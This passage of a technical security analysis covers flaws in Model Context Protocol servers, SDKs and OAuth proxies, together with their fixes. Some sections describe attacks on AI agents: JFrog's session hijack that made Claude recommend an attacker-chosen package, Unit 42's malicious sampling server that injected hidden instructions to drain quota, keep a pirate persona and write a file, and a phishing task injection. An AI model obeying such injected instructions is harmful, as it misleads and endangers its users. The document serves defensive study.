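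Langflow's MCP endpoints also let in unauthorised callers in other ways. In CVE-2026-7663, which IBM fixed in version 1.10.0, the Streamable HTTP endpoint did not properly enforce authorisation. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on another flaw explains that the function that decides which MCP projects require an API key left the default setting off its list. With one optional component switched on, the server treated callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM calls this, too, an incomplete fix of an earlier flaw. The repeated fixes suggest that Langflow's developers patched individual flaws without changing the underlying assumption that a caller with no identity could be the superuser. A safer server would refuse such callers unless the operator had explicitly chosen to allow them.

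According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Langflow*, no one had reported attacks using the October flaws by 3 November. He still advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the API keys stored on it.

### Collecting session IDs in advance

Requiring a sign-in does not protect users if one of them can work out another's session ID. This was possible in oatpp-mcp, the MCP module for the C++ web framework Oat++. The software security company JFrog found the flaw and explains it in *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025).

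When a client opened an event stream, oatpp-mcp created a session object in memory and used the object's memory address, written as a number, as the session ID. Two sessions open at the same time could not share an ID, because their objects had different addresses. But when a session ends, the program frees its memory, and many memory allocators will give the same address to a later object. A new session can therefore receive an ID that belonged to an old one.

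An attacker can exploit this by opening many sessions, recording their IDs and closing them all. When a victim later connects, the server may place the new session at one of the addresses on the attacker's list. The attacker can then find the victim's session ID by trying each ID on the list, without having to intercept traffic or guess IDs at random.

The transport determines what an attacker can do with the victim's session ID. oatpp-mcp used HTTP+SSE, which returns responses on a separate event stream. If an attacker sends a POST with the victim's session ID, the server processes the request and sends the response down the victim's stream. The attacker cannot read the response but can influence what the victim's model receives.

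JFrog calls this prompt hijacking, and demonstrated it with a Claude client and a test server that returned the names of Python packages. While a user asked Claude to find a package for image processing, the attacker sent the server many requests for a different package, using session IDs recorded earlier. Claude presented the package the attacker had requested, and the user never received the answer to her own request. If that package had been malicious and she had installed it, the attacker's code could have run on her machine.

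The client normally accepts only answers with an ID it is expecting, which gives it some protection against stray ones. JFrog calls these event IDs, but they appear to be JSON-RPC request IDs. Many clients assign them by counting up from a low number, so the attacker can send copies of the request with different low IDs until one matches a request that is still waiting for an answer. In the demonstration, the client accepted the attacker's answer and dropped the genuine one.

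Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

- The server runs oatpp-mcp with its HTTP+SSE transport, and the attacker can reach it over the network.
- The victim's session receives an address that the attacker has already recorded and is still open when the attacker uses it.
- The victim's client uses predictable request IDs and is waiting for an answer.
- The server has a tool or prompt that can return something useful to the attacker.

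The last condition limits the attack more than the name suggests, because the attacker chooses the request but the server still produces the answer. An attacker can do little with a server that reports the weather, but has almost complete control over the answer if the server repeats text from its arguments. JFrog built its test server for the demonstration and gives no success rate, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it would be against a busy public server. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw as medium, with a score of 6.8, lists all versions as vulnerable and supplies no mitigation.

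JFrog recommends generating session IDs with at least 128 bits of randomness from a cryptographically secure generator, so that an attacker cannot predict them even after seeing many earlier ones. It also advises clients to use unpredictable request IDs and to reject any answer whose ID does not match a request. These client measures help even if the server generates session IDs securely, because an attacker who obtains a session ID some other way would still have to guess the request ID to plant a false answer.

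### How long would guessing take?

A 128-bit ID can take 2¹²⁸ values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose a server has 10,000 live sessions and an attacker can try a million IDs a second. Any live session will do, so the attacker has 10,000 targets:

```
Average guesses per hit = 3.4 × 10^38 / 10^4   = 3.4 × 10^34
Time needed             = 3.4 × 10^34 / 10^6   = 3.4 × 10^28 seconds

≈ 1.1 × 10^21 years
```

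This is nearly 80 billion times the age of the universe. Even an attacker guessing a million times faster would need about 10¹⁵ years on average. With 32-bit IDs, the original attacker would find a live session in less than half a second.

Many servers use random UUIDs, a standard identifier format. A random UUID has 128 bits, but six are fixed, leaving 122 random ones. This cuts the average time to guess a valid session ID by a factor of 64, to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ years, which makes no practical difference.

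The calculation only holds if every value is equally likely. The IDs in oatpp-mcp were also long numbers, but the attacker only had to try the addresses they had recorded. With 1,000 addresses, that takes at most 1,000 requests, or a thousandth of a second at the same rate.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has never seen the session ID, but IDs can leak through logs and debugging tools. On the HTTP+SSE transport of the official Python SDK, the ID is part of the URL to which the client sends its messages. Web servers and proxies commonly log the URL of every request, so each tool call may leave another copy of the ID in a log. Streamable HTTP puts the ID in a header, which ordinary logs are less likely to include, but debugging tools often record headers. Encryption protects the ID on the network but not in a log that the server writes after decrypting the request.

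Support staff, an outside company that analyses logs, or an intruder in the logging system could then read the ID. Any of them would need one attempt to present a valid ID instead of 3.4 × 10³⁴, and a 256-bit ID would give no more protection. If the session is still open, the only remaining protection is a check on who is presenting the ID.

### A valid token with someone else's session ID

The official Python SDK lacked this check until version 1.27.2. Its session IDs were random UUIDs, so guessing one was impractical. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the SDK looked up each session by its ID alone and never compared the principal making the request with the one who had created the session. The entry for *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) in GitLab's database of software flaws gives the problem a severity score of 7.1.

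Suppose Alice and Bob both have accounts on a calendar server built with the SDK, and Bob finds Alice's session ID in a log. He sends a tool call with his own access token and her session ID. The server accepts the token because Bob is a legitimate user. It then finds Alice's session and handles the call there, without checking whether the token and the session belong to the same person.

The consequences differ between the two HTTP transports.

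| | HTTP+SSE | Streamable HTTP with sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Where the client puts the session ID | In the web address | In a header |
| Who receives the answer to Bob's call | Alice, on her event stream | Bob, in the response to his request |
| What Bob can do | Send calls in Alice's session and put unexpected answers on her stream | Send calls in Alice's session and read the results |
| Vulnerable versions | All before 1.27.2 | 1.8.0 up to the fix in 1.27.2 |

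How much Bob gains also depends on what the server keeps in the session. If a calendar tool takes the user's identity from the token on each request, Bob may see only his own events. If the session holds a remote browser in which Alice has signed in to her bank, Bob could use her bank account by making calls in her session.

The flaw affects only servers that use an HTTP transport with sessions and require authentication. It does not affect servers that use the stdio transport or Streamable HTTP without sessions. OSV also excludes servers that require no authentication, because they have no separation between users to bypass. That exclusion is reasonable for an advisory, but it does not make those servers safer. If one of them keeps private state in a session, anyone who obtains the session ID can access that state, because nothing else protects it.

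Since version 1.27.2, the SDK has recorded who created each session. It stores the OAuth client ID, which identifies the application. If the server's token-checking code supplies them, it also stores the access token's issuer, which names the authorisation server, and its subject, which identifies the user. The SDK checks the identity behind each later request against this record. If they differ, it returns the same 404 response as for a session that does not exist, so Bob cannot tell from the response whether Alice's session exists.

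The fix has a gap when many people share one OAuth client, as a hosted assistant's users may. If Alice and Bob have the same client ID and issuer, and the token-checking code does not supply the subject, the SDK treats them as one principal. It can still distinguish them from another application's users. Some servers therefore need more than the update. Their developers must pass the subject from the token to the SDK, or write an equivalent check if they have replaced the SDK's built-in authentication with their own.

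Attackers have already exploited a similar flaw in Langflow, although it involved flow IDs instead of MCP session IDs. The flaw, CVE-2026-55255, let a signed-in user run another user's flow by supplying its ID, because Langflow did not check who owned the flow. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), the security company Sysdig first saw an attacker exploit the flaw on 25 June 2026. The attacker ran other people's flows with an instruction to leak the API keys stored in them.

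Sysdig found that the same attacker put far more effort into another Langflow flaw, which allowed code execution without an account. On a server with a single owner, code execution already gives an attacker everything that the missing ownership check would. The ownership flaw matters more on a hosted service that runs each customer's code in a separate sandbox. Code execution in one sandbox does not by itself give access to the others, but if the service does not check who owns a flow, an attacker can submit the ID of a victim's flow and the service will run it with the victim's credentials.

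### What the specification requires

MCP's security guidance has rules against each of these failures. It requires servers that implement authorisation to verify every incoming request and forbids them to use sessions for authentication. The server must therefore check the access token on every call, even if the same client has just presented it.

These two rules do not cover every case. With automatic login, Langflow issued a genuine superuser token to a stranger, so checking that token on every request would not have kept the stranger out. The Python SDK required a valid token and may have satisfied both rules if they are read literally, but it let a valid user into another user's session.

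A third rule addresses that mistake. The guidance recommends that servers bind each session ID to information about the user, and suggests storing session data under a key of the form `<user_id>:<session_id>`. The server takes the user ID from the verified token, so the caller cannot choose it. If Alice's session ID is `7f3a`, the server stores her data under `alice:7f3a`. When Bob presents the same session ID with his own token, the server looks for `bob:7f3a` and finds nothing, so developers do not have to remember to check separately that the session belongs to the caller.

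This rule is only a recommendation, although it is the one that limits the damage from a leaked ID. JFrog argues that oatpp-mcp violated a requirement for session IDs to be unique and cryptographically secure, but the Model Context Protocol's March 2025 transport text says only that they "should" be, and the June version kept that wording. The text also applies to Streamable HTTP, whereas oatpp-mcp used the older transport. The security guidance is stricter and requires servers to use secure, unpredictable IDs.

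The transport text offers a cryptographic hash as one example of a secure ID, which could mislead a developer because a hash is only as hard to predict as its input. If oatpp-mcp had hashed its memory addresses, the IDs would have looked random, but an attacker could still have collected them in advance, because the same address would produce the same hash.

The recommendation on keys also needs to apply outside the session store. Langflow's MCP Tools component kept a cache that did not properly separate users, so a signed-in attacker could access another user's MCP server context. IBM fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-12763, in version 1.11.3 and gave it a severity score of only 4.2. A different part of Langflow accepted a session ID from callers who had not signed in and used it to look up stored messages. IBM's *Security Bulletin* explains that this could let a stranger retrieve other users' chat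 history in public flows with a particular memory setting. Copies of a server that share a message queue need the same kind of key in the queue, or an attacker may be able to add an event to someone else's session.

Including a user ID in the session key protects a session only if that ID identifies a single user. If a server gives everyone who uses a hosted assistant the same user ID, Alice and Bob share a key prefix, and a leaked session ID works for both of them. A server without authentication has no user ID to put in the key. Some servers can avoid the problem by keeping no sessions, which the documentation for the official Model Context Protocol C# SDK recommends as the default for HTTP servers. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, following a proposal by Alexander (2026) in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, but a server that issues state handles still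 has to check who presents them.

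## What goes wrong on a long-lived event stream?

An ordinary HTTP response returns on the connection that carried the request, so the server needs no record of where to send it. With a long-lived event stream, the server has to track which stream belongs to which client and which message belongs on which stream. If it lets clients resume broken streams, it must also store messages for clients that may reconnect. The server can also send unsolicited messages, and the client then has to decide whether to trust them.

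*Transports*, in the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, has rules for keeping these messages apart. A client may have several streams open, but the server must send each message on only one of them. The server may answer a tool call on a stream the client opened by GET only when the client is resuming a broken stream. None of these rules requires the server to check that whoever opens a stream owns the session.

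### A second connection takes over the stream

The official Ruby SDK stored only one open stream per session. When a client opened a stream, the SDK saved it without checking who the client was or whether the session already had one. GitHub's advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-33946), *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), explains how an attacker could exploit it. Suppose Alice's client has a stream open and Bob has found her session ID in a log. If Bob opens a stream with the same ID, the SDK replaces Alice's stream with his, and the server sends him the messages meant for her.

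The Ruby SDK flaw sends Bob the answers to Alice's calls without his making any, whereas the Python SDK flaw let him read at most the results of his own calls. The advisory reports that the attacker received tool responses as well as notifications. The transport rules don't allow those responses on that stream, so the Ruby SDK seems to have broken a second rule, which made the leak worse.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on the SDK's example server, with a tool that sent a notification every three seconds. As soon as the second client connected, it began receiving the notifications and the first client stopped receiving them. The victim's client showed a disconnect message, although the advisory says the victim has no indication of the hijacking. A host could detect the disconnection, but it would probably treat it as an ordinary network fault and reconnect. That would restore the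 victim's stream until the attacker connected again.

Version 0.9.2 patches the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-33946* scores it at 8.2, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026), from Croatia's emergency response team, scores it at 5.9. The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, which treat the need to obtain a session ID differently.

The Python SDK already had a partial defence. If a session has an open GET stream, the SDK refuses a second one with HTTP status 409. This protects the existing stream, but Bob could still connect before Alice's client does, or just after her connection drops, and the server would then refuse her. Checking that the connecting user owns the session prevents this. By GitHub's count in March 2026, only two of the ten official SDKs, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users. The Python SDK has since added such a check.

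Replacing one client's stream with another's is a fault in the Ruby implementation, but the missing ownership check is partly the protocol's fault, because the protocol only recommends the check. Eight of ten official SDKs leave it out, so the recommendation is probably too weak.

### An event planted through a shared queue

Operators who run several copies of a server can connect them through a shared queue, where any copy can leave a message for the one that holds the client's stream. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes how an attacker can misuse such a queue:

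1. Alice's client connects to copy A and receives the session ID `7f3a`.
2. Bob, who has obtained the ID, sends a request with it to copy B.
3. Copy B handles the request and puts the resulting event in the queue under `7f3a`.
4. Copy A checks the queue for events under `7f3a` and finds the one that Bob caused.
5. Copy A sends the event to Alice's client, which treats it as a genuine message from her calendar server.

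The effect resembles JFrog's attack on oatpp-mcp, in which an attacker's request produced an answer on the victim's stream. With a queue, the mistake and the harm can occur in different copies. Copy A may check every request it receives and still deliver Bob's event, because the request went to copy B and the queue entry doesn't identify who sent the request.

Bob can only cause events that the server produces this way, not write arbitrary messages, so he needs a tool whose output he can influence. The guidance describes two other ways to get something onto Alice's stream.

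One attack uses an abandoned request. Bob sends a tool call with Alice's session ID and cuts the connection before the answer arrives. Under the rules up to November 2025, a server should not treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, so it finishes the call. If it supports resumption, it also keeps the answer for redelivery. When Alice's client next loses its connection and requests the messages it missed, the server may include the answer to Bob's call.

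A server that follows the transport text should not do this. It is allowed to replay only messages from the stream that broke, and Bob's call had its own stream. The variant therefore works only if the server stores missed messages by session instead of by stream, which is an implementation fault. The guidance does not mention this condition.

An attacker could also use resumption to read another user's messages. A client resumes a stream by presenting an event ID, which the transport specification requires to be unique within the session but not hard to guess, so a simple counter would qualify. If Bob has Alice's session ID and the server does not check who is asking, he could guess an event ID and receive messages that she missed. The server has to check the access token and the session's owner on a request to resume, as it does on a tool call.

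The other way Bob can affect Alice is by changing her tool catalogue. Some servers change the tools they offer in response to a call. For example, a calendar server might have a tool that switches on administrative functions. Bob calls it with Alice's session ID, and the server enables tools for deleting and sharing whole calendars. It then notifies Alice's client on her stream that the catalogue has changed. Her client requests the new catalogue, and the host makes the extra tools available to her model. Alice may not notice the change. Bob's call does no damage by itself, but the model can now take actions that were unavailable when she connected.

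The combined key of user ID and session ID that protects stored session data also fixes the queue. Copy B then stores the event under Bob's user ID, where copy A never checks for Alice's messages. The server must also use this key for stored messages and the list of enabled tools, or Bob can still reach Alice through those.

MCP does not define the queue, so labelling it badly is the operator's mistake. The protocol contributes to the mistake by giving operators a single identifier that looks sufficient for routing. The client is also unlikely to catch the error, because messages on the GET stream are supposed to be unrelated to any call it has in progress, so it cannot reject an event merely because it did not request it.

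### Two clients, one request ID

A server can also send private data to the wrong user even when nobody is attacking it. The official TypeScript SDK had this problem in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) covers two separate mistakes under one number, CVE-2026-25536.

The SDK represents the server and its connection to a client as two objects, here called the server object and the transport object. Developers were supposed to create a new pair for each session, or for each request if the server had no sessions. Many reused them instead, and the SDK raised no error.

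A calendar server without sessions might use one transport object for all its clients. The object keeps a table that links each request ID to the stream that should carry the response. The SDK's standard client numbers its requests from 0, so the clients of two users, Alice and Bob, soon both send a request with ID 1.

| Step | Event | Stream recorded for request 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's client asks for her events on Friday | Alice's |
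| 2 | Bob's client asks for his events before Alice has her answer | Bob's |
| 3 | The server finishes Alice's call and looks up request 1 | Bob's |
| 4 | The server sends Alice's events to Bob | Bob's |

Bob's client is waiting for an answer with ID 1, so it accepts Alice's events as his. Alice's client receives nothing because the table no longer contains her stream. If the server had finished Bob's call first, he would have received the right answer, and his client would probably have dropped a second answer with the same ID.

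Access tokens do not prevent this mistake, because the server can check both users' tokens correctly, fetch the right events for each, and still send them to the wrong user. It affects every kind of request and can happen on a server with no unusual features.

The advisory's other issue arises when clients have their own transport objects but share a server object. The server object stores only one transport, so each new client that connects replaces the last one. If Bob connects while Alice's slow call is still running, a progress notice meant for her can go to him. So can a question for the user or a request for text from the host's model. For example, if Alice asks the server to delete some events and the server needs her confirmation, Bob might see the question, including details of her events.

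| | Shared transport object | Shared server object |
|---|---|---|
| What a new client's activity overwrites | The stream recorded for a request ID | The transport that the server object uses |
| What can reach the wrong client | The answer to any request | Progress notices, questions to the user, requests for model text and other notifications |
| Matching request IDs needed | Yes | Yes for messages sent during a call; no for notifications sent outside one |
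| Guard added in version 1.26.0 | Without sessions, a transport object refuses a second request | A connected server object refuses a second transport |

GitHub's advisory is inconsistent about whether a shared server object also misdirects final answers. It first states that the SDK sends them correctly. It then explains that an answer is misdirected if the request arrives on an older transport after another client has connected, and that the client that made the request times out. It is safer for developers to assume that final answers were at risk.

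OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1. An attacker with an account could make a leak more likely by keeping many calls open with low request IDs, but could not choose whose data they received. A server with a single client was not vulnerable, so a developer testing alone would not have seen the problem.

Besides adding the two guards in the table, version 1.26.0 stops a call that is still running from sending messages after its connection has closed. A server that reuses objects now fails with an error message to create separate ones, instead of failing silently. Developers who cannot upgrade can still create a new server object and transport object for each request or session.

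The fault is in the SDK's implementation, which used request IDs to tell clients apart, although an ID only has to be unique among one client's requests. JFrog's advice that clients choose unpredictable request IDs would have made collisions rare, but the server would still have relied on unrelated clients not choosing the same ID.

### When the server asks first

Up to November 2025, servers could send requests on an open stream, which reversed the usual direction of control. With sampling, the server writes a prompt and the host runs it on the user's model, at the user's expense.

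Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. The researchers built a server with a code-summarising tool and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which they do not name. The tool produced summaries, but it also added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent to the user's model. The researchers tried three versions of these instructions.

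In one, the prompt included an instruction to write a short story after the summary. The model generated about 1,000 extra words, which counted against the user's quota. The user saw only the summary, because the assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it. A host that shows the full text would have exposed the trick, and Unit 42 acknowledges that the result depends on the output being condensed.

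In another, the prompt led the model to include an instruction in its answer, which then became part of the conversation. The instruction was to talk like a pirate, and the assistant was still doing so when the user asked a follow-up question. The last version got the model to call a second tool that wrote a file to the user's disk. The assistant mentioned the file, but in the middle of the summary, where the user could easily miss it.

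These tests show that the attacks worked on one product, but they give no success rates and do not establish how other hosts would behave. Some of the harm also did not require sampling. A malicious server could attempt the pirate instruction and the file by putting instructions in an ordinary tool result, which the model reads anyway. Spending the user's quota on the server's own prompts is more specific to sampling.

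Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, classify sampling as a vulnerability of the protocol itself, because it lacks what they call origin authentication. The message format partly supports their view. In a sampling request, the server supplies the system prompt and the whole conversation, including messages labelled as the user's. The client knows which connection the request came from, but the model may not be able to tell that the user never wrote those messages.

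Under the protocol, the client is meant to review the server's request, which it can change, and then review the model's answer before returning it. How well this works depends on the host, which can cap the length and number of completions that a server may request, keep the user's conversation out of them, and require approval before the model uses any tool. Unit 42 recommends these limits and scanning for suspicious phrases. The limits are the stronger defence because an attacker can evade a scanner, but not a cap, by rewording an instruction.

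Questions to the user carry a different danger, because an attacker can send them through an honest server. Belt demonstrated this in *MCP Phantom Task Injection* using tasks, an experimental feature of the November 2025 revision for long-running work. The attacker uses a leaked session ID to start a task on the victim's server, with a tool that needs a password for an outside service. The server sends the password request to the session's open stream, which belongs to the victim. The victim sees a form from a server they trust and fills it in. The attacker then requests the task's result with the same session ID and receives the password.

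Belt, a penetration tester who writes under that alias, built the demonstration server. It had no authentication, used a form to request the password and returned the password in the task result. His test client approved the request automatically, so the experiment does not show how many people would be fooled.

He reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability, because the server had broken several existing rules. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using forms to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. The server must instead send the user to a separate web page so that the secret does not pass through the client. The specification also has rules on tying sessions to users and checking who may read a task's result.

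The attack can steal a password only if the server makes several mistakes together, and Belt accepts that a server following all of these rules would block it. His claim that the attack exposes a protocol design flaw affecting any implementation is therefore too broad. His better point is that the rules are scattered through the specification, so a developer may not realise that they protect against the same attack. According to Belt, Anthropic agreed that the authentication requirements for tasks and questions should be clearer, and passed the report to the maintainers.

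Even a server that never asks for passwords can show the wrong user a misleading question if it does not check who started the call. On the GET stream, the client has no call of its own to compare the question with. This part of the problem comes from the protocol, and the July 2026 revision forbids servers from sending separate requests on any stream.

### Exhausting the server or the client

Each open stream occupies a connection and some memory, so an attacker could try to open more than the server can hold. The November 2025 rules let a server close an idle connection and tell the client when to reconnect. This frees the connection, but a server that supports resuming the stream has to store messages until the client reconnects, which takes up memory.

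The published flaws mostly involve sessions that a server keeps after the client disconnects. In the Ruby SDK, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67430* (2026), sessions never expired by default, and the server deleted one only if the client requested it. An attacker without an account could start a session, disconnect and repeat this until the server ran out of memory.

Suppose each abandoned session takes up 20 kilobytes and an attacker starts 1,000 a second:

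```
Memory used per second      = 1,000 × 20 kB    = 20 MB
Time to fill 4 GB           = 4,000 MB / 20 MB = 200 seconds

With a ten-minute timeout:
Sessions held at one time   = 1,000 × 600      = 600,000
Memory needed               = 600,000 × 20 kB  = 12 GB
```

At this rate, the server's memory would be full before a ten-minute timeout ended the first session. The server therefore also needs a cap on the number of sessions, and preferably a limit on how quickly one caller can create them.

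OSV's *CVE-2026-67430* (2026) lists Ruby SDK versions before 0.23.0 as vulnerable and rates the flaw medium, at 5.3. Snyk's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling Affecting mcp package* recommends that operators of older versions set the idle timeout themselves. Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications, had a similar flaw in version 2.0.0. Spring's *Unbounded persistent session allocation via repeated initialize requests* (2026) explains that the framework set no limit on sessions and required no authentication by default. Version 2.0.1 fixes the flaw.

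The Python SDK had the same problem in its default mode. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that the server kept a session's entry even after the client ended the session, and also kept entries for sessions whose first request it had refused. An older flaw in the same SDK let a client crash the whole server without opening many sessions. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53365* (2025), the client could open a session and deliberately trigger an error, after which the server needed a restart. Version 1.10.0 fixed that flaw.

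A malicious server can also exhaust a client's memory. In an event stream, a blank line marks the end of each event. The PHP SDK's client stored incoming data until it found that line, with no limit on the amount. According to DevGuard, a database of security advisories, a server could keep sending data without a blank line until the client ran out of memory and crashed. OSV's *CVE-2026-53965* (2026) lists the vulnerable versions as 0.5.0 to 0.7.0, and Packagist's *PKSA-p9gd-j6gr-6f9t Security Advisory* shows that the range ends before 0.7.1.

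These are all implementation faults, because MCP allows a server to end a session at any time and does not require a client to accept events of unlimited size. The session flaws affect only servers that keep sessions, but any client that reads event streams needs a limit on event size.

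## How does a tool server come to act on the wrong person's permission?

A valid access token shows that an authorisation server issued it and that it has not expired, but not that whoever presents it may take the requested action. Before the calendar server deletes an event for Alice, it has to check that she approved the client making the request, that the token is for the calendar server, that the token's scopes include deletion, and that she may edit that calendar. If the server skips one of these checks, it may use Alice's authority, or its own, on behalf of someone else. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

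### Two sign-ins behind one server

Many companies can't use their existing login system as the authorisation server for MCP, because it doesn't let unknown clients register themselves. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorisation servers the company tested (4%) supported such registration.

Companies get around this by putting a proxy in front of their existing service. The proxy acts as an authorisation server with open registration for the AI application, and as a single client of the company's own login service, with a fixed ID that somebody registered by hand. After a sign-in, the application holds one token for the proxy, and the proxy holds another for the service behind it. Zhou and colleagues tested sign-in on 119 servers and found that 81 had a second sign-in of this kind.

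Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists four conditions that together make a proxy vulnerable to a confused-deputy attack:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the login service.
- Any client can register with the proxy and receive its own ID.
- The login service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that she has consented.
- The proxy does not ask for the user's consent to each new client before it forwards her to the login service.

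Suppose the calendar company runs such a proxy, and its login service knows the proxy as `calendar-proxy`. Bob, who has no account there, can attack Alice as follows:

1. Alice connects her assistant to the proxy. The login service asks whether `calendar-proxy` may use her calendar. She agrees, and the service stores a consent cookie in her browser.
2. Bob registers his own client with the proxy and gives an address on his website as its redirect URI.
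3. Bob sends Alice a link that starts a sign-in for his client.
4. Alice opens the link while she is still signed in. The proxy forwards her browser to the login service under the ID `calendar-proxy`. The login service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The login service returns an authorisation code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token to Alice's calendar. The proxy then creates a code of its own and sends it, through her browser, to Bob's website.
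6. Bob exchanges that code for an access token and calls the proxy's tools as Alice.

Alice has clicked one link and has not been asked to approve anything. The login service had her consent for `calendar-proxy`, but it could not identify the client using the proxy this time. PKCE offers no protection, because it ties a code to the client that started the sign-in, and Bob's client started this one.

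### Which step does each defence break?

Requiring consent for each client stops the attack before step 4. The proxy shows Alice its own page, which must name Bob's client, list the scopes it requests and display its redirect URI. The proxy stores her answer for that client alone, so her earlier approval of the assistant's client doesn't cover Bob's. But Bob chose his client's name and can make it look familiar. Obsidian Security also found consent pages that showed neither the client's name nor the redirect URI, which gave users little basis for refusing.

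Exact redirect matching does not stop the attack described above, because Bob uses the address that he registered. It stops a variation in which he copies the client ID of Alice's assistant, which she has already approved, and substitutes his own address. The proxy rejects that request before forwarding Alice, because the address doesn't match the registered one. To block Bob at step 2, the proxy has to restrict which addresses a client may register. Obsidian Security saw servers that accepted only localhost, the private link schemes of desktop applications, and approved domains. This works, but the operator has to approve each new web-based assistant, which loses much of the convenience of open registration.

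Obsidian Security also found a way around the consent page. Bob opens his own link and approves his own client on the proxy's page, so the proxy records consent from Bob rather than Alice. When the proxy tries to forward him to the login service, he stops and sends that onward link to Alice. Her browser goes directly to the login service, which finds her cookie, and the attack continues from step 5.

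A random state value closes this gap. The proxy creates it once a user has approved a client, stores it in a cookie in that user's browser, and includes it in the request to the login service, which returns it with the code. When Alice's browser arrives at the proxy with Bob's state value, it has no matching cookie, so the proxy rejects the sign-in at step 5 and issues no code of its own. The proxy must set the cookie only after the user approves. If it set the cookie when it displayed the consent page, a browser could hold a matching value even though its user had approved nothing.

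The researchers also bypassed this check on the MCP server of the website builder Wix. A site's subdomains can normally set cookies for the whole domain, so an attacker who controls a neglected subdomain can plant his own cookie in Alice's browser before sending her the onward link. The two values then match because the attacker supplied both. The researchers simulated the subdomain takeover by changing settings on their own test machine, and did not show that a real Wix subdomain could be taken over. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents the attack, because browsers then reject the cookie if a subdomain tries to set it for the whole domain.

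| Defence | Where it stops Bob | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each client | Before step 4 | Alice may trust a misleading name, or Bob may give the consent himself |
| Exact redirect matching | Before step 4, if Bob reuses an approved client ID | Bob can register his own client with his own address |
| Limits on the addresses clients may register | Step 2 | Clients that registered before the limits |
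| State value set only after consent | Step 5 | Bob may plant his own cookie through a subdomain |
| `__Host-` cookie name | When Bob tries to plant the cookie | Flaws on the proxy's own host |

### Account takeovers in working products

Obsidian Security reported one-click account takeover flaws to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September. One was Square, a payment company whose MCP server let an assistant query merchant data and process transactions. Square's proxy had a consent page but did not tie the approval to the browser that completed the sign-in. The researchers approved their own client, captured the link to the next step and opened it as a test victim who had used the server before. They received a token that gave access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details.

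Square had already received a report of the same flaw from someone else. It responded by restricting the redirect URIs that clients could register, but only for new registrations. Anyone who had registered a client earlier could still carry out the attack, so a fix of this kind also has to cover existing clients.

Another company, which Obsidian Security does not name, asked for no consent at either layer. Its proxy also put the client's redirect URI inside the state value, where an attacker could decode and change it without registering a client. Zhou and colleagues found that 40 of the 81 servers with a second sign-in carried routing information in the state value, and that seven servers in their sample accepted an altered address. A proxy can avoid this by storing the address server-side and sending only a random reference to it.

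This kind of takeover is older than MCP. Luo (2025), in *Back to the Future*, recalls a 2024 presentation of one-click attacks on 24 major platforms for smart homes, voice assistants and workflow automation. These platforms also held access tokens for many users. Obsidian Security traces the MCP cases to a mismatch between the specification, which describes a separate authorisation server, and the proxies that companies build. Operators are at fault for the missing checks, but MCP made these mistakes more likely by relying on open registration when few login services supported it. The maintainers added detailed guidance on these attacks to the November 2025 revision.

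Client ID metadata documents, a newer way to identify clients, may let more companies do without a proxy. When Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorisation servers, only three supported these documents. Each client still needs the user's consent, since Bob can publish a metadata document for his own client too. But the document ties the client to a web domain, which the server can show to the user or check against a list.

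### A mail token at the calendar server

A tool server can also be too generous about the tokens it accepts. Suppose Alice's employer uses one login service for both mail and calendars. Alice has allowed a newsletter tool to read her mail, and Bob has stolen the tool's access token. The token is a signed block of data with these fields, among others:

```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "alice",
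 "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
 "scope": "read"}
```

Bob presents this token to the calendar server. The signature is genuine, the server trusts the issuer (`iss`), and the subject (`sub`) is Alice. Only the audience (`aud`) shows that the token is for the mail service. If the calendar server doesn't compare that field with its own address, it treats Bob as Alice and shows him her events. The calendar is then only as secure as the newsletter tool. A scope check may not help, because a general scope such as `read` can exist on both services.

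The damage grows if the calendar server forwards the token, which is called token passthrough. Suppose the calendar server can email invitations and forwards the token it received to the mail service. The mail service accepts the token because its own address is in the audience field. The mail service may admit only requests from the company's internal network, in which case Bob could not have used the token there himself. The calendar server is inside that network, so the requests he sends through it are admitted. The mail service's logs may attribute those requests to the newsletter tool, which makes the theft harder to trace, and any per-client request limit may count them against the wrong client.

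Passthrough is a problem even when nobody has stolen a token. A client with a token that the underlying service accepts can bypass the tool server and all its controls. At the unnamed company in Obsidian Security's research, the token the proxy gave clients contained the user's name and access key for the underlying service. An attacker who took over a session could therefore call that service directly, without being limited to the tools on offer.

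MCP forbids token passthrough, so a calendar server that needs the mail service must get a separate token for it. This makes the server a two-token proxy, with the same confused-deputy risk. The trade-off is still worthwhile because an operator can make a proxy safe by fixing its consent checks, while a service that receives forwarded tokens has no reliable way to find out who is using them.

Audience checks also cause trouble in normal use. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) classifies problems reported in public code repositories, including servers that forwarded tokens without verifying them properly. In another case, from the zen-mcp-server project, a mismatch in one of the token's fields made validation fail and blocked the request. A developer who sees that error may be tempted to turn the check off instead of correcting the expected value.

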